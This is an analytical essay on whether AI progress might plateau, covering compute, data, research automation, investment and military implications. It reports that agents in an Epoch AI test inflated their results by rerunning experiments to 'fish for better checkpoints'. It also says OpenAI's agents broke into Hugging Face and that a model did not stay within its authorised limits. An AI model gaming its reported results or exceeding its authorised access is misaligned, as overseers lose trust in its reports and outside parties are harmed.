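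Until recently TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, used its most advanced capacity mostly for mobile phones. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity, so their share can double only once more. After that TSMC would have to build new factories, and those need extremely complicated machines that only one company, ASML, makes. Even at full stretch, ASML might allow world chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also kept getting 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by this factor:

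1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, or a little over 50% a year

Compute now grows ninefold in two years. At the slower rate, the same increase would take about five years. Better algorithms would make up some of the difference, because they currently about triple what each unit of compute can achieve every year. If that continued, the progress that compute and algorithms now produce together in two years would take just under three. 80,000 Hours gives a range of three to five years, which fits both calculations well.

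Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers need compute to run experiments. Keeping up the pace also takes more and more researchers, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can keep growing at that rate for decades. If growth in both compute and research staff slowed dramatically, progress that now takes two years might take five to seven.

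These estimates roughly indicate how METR's time horizons would change. In September 2026 the best models could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and if the trend since 2024 continues, they will reach month-long tasks in 2028. Going from a month to a year would take about 3.6 more doublings. The table lengthens the current doubling time of four months in line with these estimates.

| Conditions | Time per doubling | From month-long to year-long tasks |
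|---|---|---|
| Present pace continues | 4 months | 14 months |
| Compute growth slows | 6 to 10 months | 2 to 3 years |
| Compute and research staff both slow | 10 to 14 months | 3 to 4 years |

The calculation assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of underlying progress. A model that can manage a month-long project may already have most of the skills for a year-long one, in which case the later doublings would come faster. Even in the bottom row, progress slows but doesn't stop.

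Electricity could hold developers back at about the same time. If AI chips keep selling at the current rate, they will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would bring that to 40%. Power stations take years to build, and many people don't want data centres near them. In early November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

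But enough money could relieve most of these shortages. Electricity makes up only a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC spent only $150 billion on capital investment over five years, and could spend far more if its customers earned trillions. The leading developers' annualised revenue is around $100 billion and has more than tripled every year since 2022. Another hundredfold increase in training compute would cost trillions of dollars, which developers could afford only if their revenue kept growing at roughly that pace.

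80,000 Hours therefore argues that by some time between 2028 and 2032, either AI will be good enough to pay for its own expansion and do much of the research, or progress will slow. If AGI, which it defines as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, hasn't arrived by then, it will become substantially less likely to arrive in any given year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also projects a gradual slowdown in compute growth.

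This is a good argument that the present pace can't last, but a weaker one for when it will end. The 2029 figure depends on how many machines a single company can build, and few customers have ever had as much reason to help a supplier expand. If AI were close to AGI in 2030, progress at a third of the present speed could still get it there within a few years. So the argument doesn't imply that AGI will arrive either by 2030 or not for a very long time.

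A war could stop the supply of chips much more abruptly. In February 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. Developers could keep working for a while with the chips they already had, and new factories elsewhere might restore some supply within a couple of years.

### Falling returns

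Developers could also have plenty of compute and get less and less from it. Under the scaling law described earlier, a developer who wants to shrink the removable part of the error to a fraction f of its present size must multiply compute by:

f^(−1/a)

If the exponent a is 0.05, as in the earlier example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining removable error by 11%. Halving that error would take about a million times as much compute.

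The speed of improvement therefore depends on how fast compute multiplies.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Time for each 11% cut in removable error |
|---|---|
| Fourfold, the recent pace | 1.7 years |
| 1.56-fold, if ASML's output is the limit | 5 years |
| 1.3-fold, with flat spending and better chips | 9 years |

When spending on compute stops growing, the slowdown can look like a technical limit. If spending stayed flat and chips did not improve, a developer could get ten times the compute only by saving ten years of its compute budget for a single training run. Another tenfold increase would take a hundred years of saving. No developer would do this, and better algorithms would help in the meantime.

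Reinforcement learning has hidden some of this effect. In 2024 it took up a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could increase it enormously by moving compute from elsewhere. It now takes up more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. Hobbs and colleagues expected this source of rapid growth to run out by 2026.

Overall progress doesn't seem to have slowed yet. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures. Epoch AI itself estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024.

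A panel of 12 experts took a gloomier view of scaling in November 2026. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes such a panel every five years. Constantin reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. This change of method would lead to a plateau only if the new methods also fell short.

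80,000 Hours thinks pretraining grew more slowly because developers shifted their spending to reinforcement learning, which offered faster gains, rather than because pretraining had stopped working. Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of the trend on a combination of benchmarks, and the leading explanation is that it had a much larger pretraining run.

Forecasts of falling returns also have a poor record so far. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article, though not sceptical of AI progress, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 AI had solved almost all the problems in even the hardest tier.

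### Running out of data

Pretraining uses text that people have written, and developers need far more of it each year. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the data used to train frontier models has grown 2.6-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, even a reserve a hundred times the size of today's training sets would last less than five years.

Developers can replace some human-written training text with text written by models. For instance, they give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the solutions that a program has found correct, and train the next model on them. These solutions are often better training material than the internet, because they include all the reasoning and the answers are right. The next model can then solve harder problems, which yields more material. This works as long as a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

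The shortage of data matters most for work that no program can check, such as business strategy or deciding which research to pursue. Training on checkable problems seems to help somewhat with this work too. OpenAI's o1 got better at legal reasoning, apparently without special training in it, and METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier and cleaner tasks in its suite. Developers can also have one model grade another's answers, since recognising a good plan is often easier than coming up with one. But a grader that shares the model's blind spots will reward the resulting mistakes, and in METR's November 2026 tests AI was still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

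Some skills may also require data that nobody has collected. A developer that wanted to train AI to run a factory might have to put it to work in many factories and wait years for the results. More compute would do little to shorten that wait. The wait would slow progress in such jobs even if AI improved quickly at mathematics and programming.

### Learning on the job

Patel argues that AI still can't do most office jobs because models don't learn from experience after release. If he is right, scaling could continue without giving AI an ability that most jobs require. Hobbs and colleagues report that some experts think today's systems rely mainly on sophisticated memorisation and on filling the gaps between things they have seen. On that view, progress would eventually become too expensive without a more flexible kind of reasoning that needs less data. Other researchers think the models do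 reason to some extent.

80,000 Hours thinks larger pretraining runs and longer context windows might be enough. A context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once, so a model with a very long one could reread months of notes instead of remembering them. People learn messy jobs with at most a few decades of practice, which suggests that a machine could too, but this doesn't show how long researchers will need to work out how to build one.

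### Original research

AI that could do original research might find ways around all the limits described so far. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested this ability by checking whether an AI agent could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the model had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

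Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When compared at similar running times, and counting only the part of the method within the task's scope, it achieved 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew.

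Both agents also inflated their results. They reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved during training. A laboratory using such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would take up much of the time they saved.

The models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye stress that these are early results and that the models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. The test also covers only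 one discovery, and most human researchers given the same task would presumably not have found SDPO either.

Other tests also suggest that AI agents struggle to do original research. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks on research themes that people had chosen. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes frontier agents' poor performance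 on such research as an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether AI would have to overcome it to improve itself.

Agents do much better when they have a score to aim at. Anthropic gave nine of them a problem in which a weak model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score runs from 0, for no improvement on the weak model, to 1, for matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent a week adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison slightly favors the agents, because the researchers were only tuning earlier methods, but it shows how much a clear measure of success can help.

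AI agents' scores are also rising fast on *PostTrainBench*, which gives them ten hours on one chip to turn a raw language model into a useful one. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports a rise from 9.9% for one Anthropic model to 23.2% for another about six months later. The conference version of the *PostTrainBench* paper reports 27.9% for the best agent and 51.1% for the versions that professional developers produced.

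AI can also speed up the work of people who have original ideas, even if it has none itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

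The parts that AI can't do limit how far this help goes. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

How much AI speeds up a research project depends on the share of the work it speeds up and how much faster it makes that share. If AI does half of the project 10 times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times faster. If it does that half 100 times faster, the whole project still goes just under 2 times faster. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its newest models, although one said an agent had suggested important ones. As long as people supply most of the key ideas, the supply of human ideas will limit the pace of research.

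### Adding more agents

A million AI agents might make a discovery that one agent can't. Genewein and colleagues expect large groups of agents to surpass human organisations, and several models of an intelligence explosion assume that more artificial researchers bring more progress, sometimes more than proportionally. One, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

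Naam argues that running more agents in parallel mainly makes work faster. Many agents can share a job that splits into independent parts, but a hard problem often depends on a single insight, and then most of them repeat one another's attempts. If each agent independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the answer, a thousand agents together would have a 63% chance and 5,000 would have a 99% chance, so adding more after that would make almost no difference. If the answer is beyond the model altogether, adding copies won't help at all.

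Naam compares different cases using a power law, in which output grows as input raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With 0.2 it takes 32 times, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. He finds that in the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents, the ability to solve harder problems grows even more slowly, with each tenfold increase in the number of agents bringing the same small gain or a shrinking one.

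He also notes that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments grew as a power of token use, the exponent would be about 0.1. This estimate is rough because researchers also use agents for other work and the supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run.

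The best counterexample is OpenAI's announcement in 2026 that around 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Their combined running time was about a century. Naam replies that we can't tell from the number of agents how much the additional ones contributed. A few hundred might have found the same proof in a few months, in which case the rest only added speed, or they might never have found it. A mathematical proof is also unusually easy to check, so one agent's success can benefit the whole group at once.

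Naam (2026) concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the data are poor. His argument is also about running more copies of a given model, and weak returns to doing that won't cause a plateau if developers keep producing better models by other means. Weak returns matter most once models have stopped improving, because they make it less likely that running more copies would restart progress.

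### Deciding to stop

Developers could also halt progress on purpose, and in 2026 they did so briefly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause on training its most capable models, testing them and using them with software tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

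Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States was not going to slow down.

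The pauses had little visible effect on the frontier. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents' work a day, 62% more than in September. Before the end of the year Epoch AI was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Some effort did move towards safety. OpenAI recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January.

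A deliberate plateau would need most leading developers, and probably both the American and Chinese governments, to hold back for years. It would differ from a technical limit because developers would still know how to make progress. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and researchers could keep publishing ideas unless the agreement covered those too. When the pause ended, or when one company broke it, AI could make several years' worth of progress in a short time.

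### How likely a plateau is

Few forecasters give a probability that progress will halt, and those who do define a halt differently. *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for European decision-makers from Germany's appliedAI Institute, gives a plateau a 5% chance over the 36 months from August 2026. It defines a plateau as only marginal improvement on the capabilities of current frontier models, with most gains coming in cost, speed and reliability. It gives a 50% chance that progress continues at about the recent pace and a 45% chance that it accelerates.

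80,000 Hours estimates a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within a few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of all other outcomes. These other outcomes include a future in which AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks but never masters long, ill-defined ones, so the world stays fairly normal for decades. The estimates assume no major pause, and the organisation says they can shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

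| Source | What it counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI Institute | Only marginal improvement in capabilities | To August 2029 | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | No transformative AI, whether or not narrower abilities keep improving | To 2036 | About 30% |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Capabilities stay largely unchanged | To 2030 | Plausible, no figure given |

The first two figures are compatible. 80,000 Hours expects all the main sources of progress to last until at least 2028, so most of appliedAI's three years fall before the expected shortages of chips and researchers. A constant 5% risk in every three-year period would add up to about 23% over 15 years, and the risk per period would presumably rise once those shortages began. The institute's three categories leave out continued progress at, say, a third of the present speed, although most of the evidence on chips, power and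 research staff suggests such a slowdown in the early 2030s.

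## What a halt would do to investment in AI

Companies are building data centres because they expect AI to keep improving and customers to pay much more for the results. If AI stopped improving, investors would have to work out what the existing systems alone were worth.

### Spending ahead of revenue

According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, mostly on chips and data centres. The leading AI developers, by comparison, have annualised revenue of around $100 billion. The Stanford panel whose report Constantin describes says AI "is not yet paying its way".

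OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, about 15 times its annualised revenue. Its finance chief said publicly that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The sources blame the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 for much of the shortfall.

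Anthropic has agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some are conditional, according to a New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). It has to book much of the computing capacity they cover years before it knows how much customers will use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, which would mean the company is betting that AI progress will not plateau.

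The four largest technology firms used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but most no longer can. They and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the giant cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

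Technology firms also have to recover the cost of the chips quickly. They typically write them off over five or six years, whereas the owner of a power station has decades to recover its cost.

### What one year's spending has to earn

A simple calculation shows how much depends on growth. Take $730 billion as the outlay for 2026, spread it over five years, and assume that half of AI revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs:

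yearly revenue needed = 730 / (5 × 0.5) = $292 billion

This is nearly three times the current revenue of the leading developers. With a margin of 30% instead of 50%, the firms would need revenue of $487 billion a year. The table uses the 50% margin and starts from revenue of $100 billion in 2026.

| AI revenue from 2027 to 2031 | Revenue in 2031 | Five-year total | Share of the 2026 outlay recovered |
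|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | $100 billion | $500 billion | 34% |
| Grows 25% a year | $305 billion | $1,026 billion | 70% |
| Grows 38% a year | $501 billion | $1,454 billion | 100% |
| Doubles for three years, then stays flat | $800 billion | $3,000 billion | 205% |

If growth stopped completely, the firms would lose about two-thirds of one year's outlay. If revenue doubled for three more years, which would be slower than its recent growth, they would recover the outlay twice over. They would need the surplus, though, because they would keep building. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026) reports a forecast that the four largest cloud companies will have $935 billion in capital spending in 2027.

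The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Some of the spending is unrelated to AI, and buildings last longer than chips. The $100 billion also excludes what the big firms earn by using AI in search and advertising, or by renting chips to other businesses. But the calculation also omits interest and everything the firms spent before 2026.

Revenue could keep growing after capability stops improving, so the 38% row deserves the most attention. Growth of 38% would be a sharp slowdown for AI, but it is fast for a product that isn't getting better. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and stalled after GPT-6.2, which suggests that customers pay for improvement. However, sales may have stalled partly because some customers preferred a rival's model, and if progress halted, no rival would have a much better one.

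There is also evidence that customers spend more as they find more uses for AI. By September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and found that 73% expected to raise their AI budgets and none planned to cut them. Models improved a great deal over the same period, so this evidence doesn't show what customers would do if improvement stopped.

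### How a correction would spread

Share prices would react first because they depend on profits that investors expect years from now. A standard formula values a share at:

price = next year's payout / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the expected yearly growth of the payout. If r is 9% and g is 6%, the share is worth 33 times the payout. If investors cut their growth forecast to 3%, it is worth only 17 times the payout, even though the company's earnings haven't changed.

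Investors had a partial preview of a halt in autumn 2026, when AI shares fell even though AI was still improving. The brokerage JM Financial blamed higher interest rates, political resistance to data centres and the quality of the financing. By 25 November the main American index of chip shares had fallen more than 43% from its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell to 11% below the price at which the company had sold them the week before, but by 3 December they were 45% above that price, so investors evidently had very little idea what the company was worth.

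Lenders would then demand higher interest rates. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has borrowed heavily to expand, and in late November the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18%. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the cost of insuring against default also hit record levels for Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX. A company that has to borrow at 18% can't profitably build a data centre that earns 10%, even if it has customers waiting.

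Chipmakers would be badly exposed because their sales depend on customers expanding their capacity. Suppose a cloud company has doubled its chip purchases every year and its chips last five years. If it decides in 2027 to keep its capacity constant, it only has to replace the chips it bought in 2022, so its orders fall to a sixteenth of the 2026 level. Real orders would fall less if people kept finding new uses for AI. But in a real plateau, chipmakers would probably lose the support of rising revenue that they had in the 2026 sell-off, when Nvidia's quarterly revenue was still twice what it had been a year earlier.

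Some suppliers would lose in two ways. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, according to JM Financial, so it could lose OpenAI's orders and become liable for its rent. In other, circular deals, a technology giant invests in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy computing power from the same giant. Newmoney's *AI* (2026), summarising the Bank of England's concerns, explains that such deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is and who would bear the losses.

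If investment fell, developers would have to cut research. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it would not run out of money at once, but it recently had to accept a smaller funding round and a lower valuation than it wanted. The most expensive experiments would be the obvious ones to cut, but they are also among the most likely to end a plateau. Start-ups with little revenue would have less time, since many need new investment every year or two.

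### Whether it would cause a recession

In the UK government's Slow Burn scenario, the market correction comes in 2028. Credit and business investment in Britain shrink and many start-ups collapse, while the large technology companies prove resilient. Growth slows for a while without a recession, and the market has mostly recovered by 2030.

That is a plausible outcome for Britain, which makes few of the chips and builds few of the largest data centres. The United States, South Korea and Taiwan would have more to lose. If the four big American firms halved their capital spending, the direct cut would equal a little over 1% of American GDP, though part of the cut would fall on imports. Households that had lost money on shares would probably spend less too.

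In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought an AI bust was unlikely to become a wider financial crisis because companies weren't relying on debt to pay for the boom. This argument is much weaker now. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has also warned that profits could arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). If AI stopped improving, slow adoption would delay profits in this way, and companies that had borrowed would still owe interest in the meantime.

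The Bank found that the autumn sell-off had only limited spillovers beyond AI. It also thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world, so a halt could make borrowing cheaper for everyone else. But the risk grows as debt builds up. According to forecasts cited by the European Central Bank and reported in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026), America's biggest technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. A plateau that began in 2030 would leave far more unpaid debt than one that began in 2026.

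### Fibre, chips and earlier AI winters

JM Financial compares the present AI boom to the telecoms boom that ended in 2000. In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products, and lost it when the customers failed. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Most of the new fibre lay unused for years, but later owners bought it cheaply and used it for video streaming and cloud computing.

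Chips left over after a halt would stay useful for less time than fibre-optic cable. Fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, whereas a chip never gets faster. If the same money keeps buying 1.5 times as much computing power each year, it will buy 7.6 times as much after five years. A five-year-old chip would then be worth at most 13% of its original price, and less if it used more electricity than a new one for the same work.

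A plateau might slow this decline. Chipmakers with shrinking sales would have less to spend on new designs, and old chips could keep running models that had stopped changing. Universities and small companies might buy these chips cheaply, as later internet companies did with fibre. But the data centre buildings and their grid connections are probably the closest equivalent to fibre, since they will be useful for decades whatever machines they contain.

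The earlier AI winters did far less economic damage, mainly because the industry was tiny. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to withdraw most of its support for AI research, and American military funding shrank around the same time. In the late 1980s companies stopped buying expensive computers designed for AI programs once ordinary workstations could run them. These setbacks ended careers and ruined a few specialised firms, but had little effect on anyone else.

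AI researchers in the 1980s depended on a few government agencies, and few people used what they made. Today's developers have paying customers, so research could go through an AI winter while the use of AI kept growing. The economy would be more exposed than it was in the 1980s, because pension funds and banks now have a great deal of money in AI.

### Why the companies might survive

Developers spend heavily on training new models, and they could stop if training no longer brought improvement. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). (Its much larger net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge that reflected the company's rising value.) Suppose half of the spending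 on computing and infrastructure went on developing new models. Without that half, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion, or 23% of revenue.

Anthropic was already close to breaking even. It made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, between April and June, and Mowshowitz notes that the company has $131 billion on hand. OpenAI loses far more money on less revenue. If it spread its $750 billion of computing commitments evenly over 2027 to 2030, it would owe almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current annual revenue. It would have to renegotiate, and its suppliers would bear part of the loss.

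Competition would be a problem for both companies. Customers pay a premium for the best models, and developers keep that premium by training better ones. Once open-weight models caught up, customers could get the same quality for little more than the cost of running a model. Much of what developers saved on training would go to customers as lower prices.

The giant cloud companies are in a much stronger position. The five in the PYMNTS count took in about $199 billion from operations in one quarter. If they halved their capital spending, they would have more than $80 billion a quarter left over, although they would still have to write off chips they no longer needed. Croucher is therefore right that bad news for AI's investors would not necessarily harm AI itself.

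### Who might gain

The "Plateau" scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* suggests that Europe could benefit. In the scenario, as American investment stalls, European governments and private funds put billions into AI and build on models that others have published. Developers learn to compress the best models to run on phones and laptops, and communities adapt them to their own languages and needs.

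In early 2027 FrontierAI, the fictional leading American company, makes a last attempt to restart progress with a training run that uses five times as much compute as any previous public model. In one ending, "A bright winter", the new system is only slightly better. AI shares plunge, funding rounds collapse, and start-ups close or turn to consulting, but the largest firms survive. People keep using AI at low prices. Investors cautiously return during 2028, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

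In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the gamble works. Another American company soon publishes the weights of a comparable model, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of ransomware follows. Governments in the United States, Europe and China hastily ban the publication of models above a certain size. This ending is about a plateau that turns out to be temporary. Europe suffers because it had come to rely on open models and saw no reason to restrict them.

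The scenario has AI levelling off by late 2026, which didn't happen, but its account of who would gain doesn't depend on the date. Its optimism about Europe is harder to accept, since European companies might come to depend on Chinese models, as many countries do in Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, competition shifts to price and large-scale deployment, which favours China's energy supply and manufacturing capacity. European businesses would still benefit as buyers, since they could use models that others had paid to develop, on chips bought by others at peak prices.

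## Military power if AI stops improving

Armed forces mostly buy AI that private companies have paid to develop. If AI stopped improving, every major power could have roughly the same models within a year or so, because open-weight models have been only months behind the frontier. How far that would even out military power depends on how AI affects war, which researchers disagree about.

Some expect a decisive advantage to go to the first country whose AI reaches a certain level of capability. If that AI could do the work of thousands of brilliant scientists and strategists, the country might disarm its rivals before they caught up. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that the essays *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* examined how rapid progress could turn even a small early lead into a decisive advantage.

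Others think AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, which helped whichever armies found good uses for them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military capabilities in President Biden's Pentagon, takes this view in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He thinks people who look for AI's equivalent of the nuclear weapon are missing the point, and that a technical breakthrough is not the same as a government putting it to use.

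A plateau would rule out the first kind of advantage unless AI had passed the threshold before it stopped improving. Pruet and colleagues give one reason to think it might have. Many military moves look attractive but turn out to be mistakes several steps later, for example when an advancing army outruns its supplies. If the mistake appears at the eighth step, a planner can avoid it by looking eight steps ahead instead of seven, so a small difference in ability could have a large effect.

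Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that better planning reliably wins wars. Competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect planner sometimes loses. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had recognised the deception sooner, they could have encircled the attacking army. An AI might have identified the best plan available to Germany, but even that plan could have failed. Moreover, if AI stops improving, a country could plan better than its rival only by using more compute on each plan or by adapting the same models more cleverly.

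### What each military use requires

In the same ChinaTalk interview, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, divides military AI into three kinds. Insight means extracting intelligence from data, such as spotting tanks in satellite images. Autonomy means a machine navigates or attacks with little human control. Decision support means helping commanders combine information and coordinate their forces. AI already does some of each.

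| Use | AI it needs | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone over the last stretch to its target | Narrow image recognition | In use in Ukraine |
| Finding and listing targets | Image recognition, with language models to organise the work | In use by American forces |
| Summarising intelligence and helping staff to plan | Current language models, with people checking | In use |
| Breaking into computer networks | Current frontier models | Possible, as tests and real incidents have shown |
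| Coordinating large swarms of drones | Better models small enough to carry, and radio links that survive jamming | Immature |
| Flying a fighter without a pilot on any mission | Reliable judgement in cluttered and unfamiliar settings | Years away |
| Destroying all of a rival's nuclear forces at once | Far more than human ability, if it is possible at all | No known system |

Many useful parts of planning a war don't require AGI, even if doing the whole job might seem to. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives the example of narrow algorithms that improve logistics or battlefield communications.

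The effect of a plateau on pilotless fighters is harder to judge. Joshi reports that the Royal Air Force does not expect to have a viable one before 2040. Horowitz suspects that air forces underestimate how fast AI will improve but may be right about how long they will take to design and build the aircraft. A plateau would make their forecasts of AI look more accurate, but it would not speed up design or construction.

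A disarming first strike is much further off than anything else in the table. Weisiger points out that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, and that a single surviving weapon could do intolerable damage. Suppose a country has six missile submarines at sea, and an attacker can locate each of them 90% of the time. If the chances are independent, the attacker can locate all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). It would also have to destroy all six at once, along with any missiles on land. A cyberattack could not reliably disarm the country either, since AI has no dependable way into systems kept disconnected from other networks.

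### Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

Most drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. Jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone just before it reaches the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target, and the drone recognises it and flies the last stretch by itself. Joshi says the distance drones can fly this way has grown from a few hundred metres to as much as two kilometres in some cases.

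Average pilots hit their targets perhaps 15% to 20% of the time, he says, and elite pilots up to 75%. With AI guidance the rate is above 80%, after about half an hour of training. A study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found a similar rise, from between 10% and 20% of drones reaching their targets to between 70% and 80%. One Ukrainian company sells the guidance module for $300. The effect on cost is easy to work out:

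cost per hit = cost of one drone / share of drones that hit

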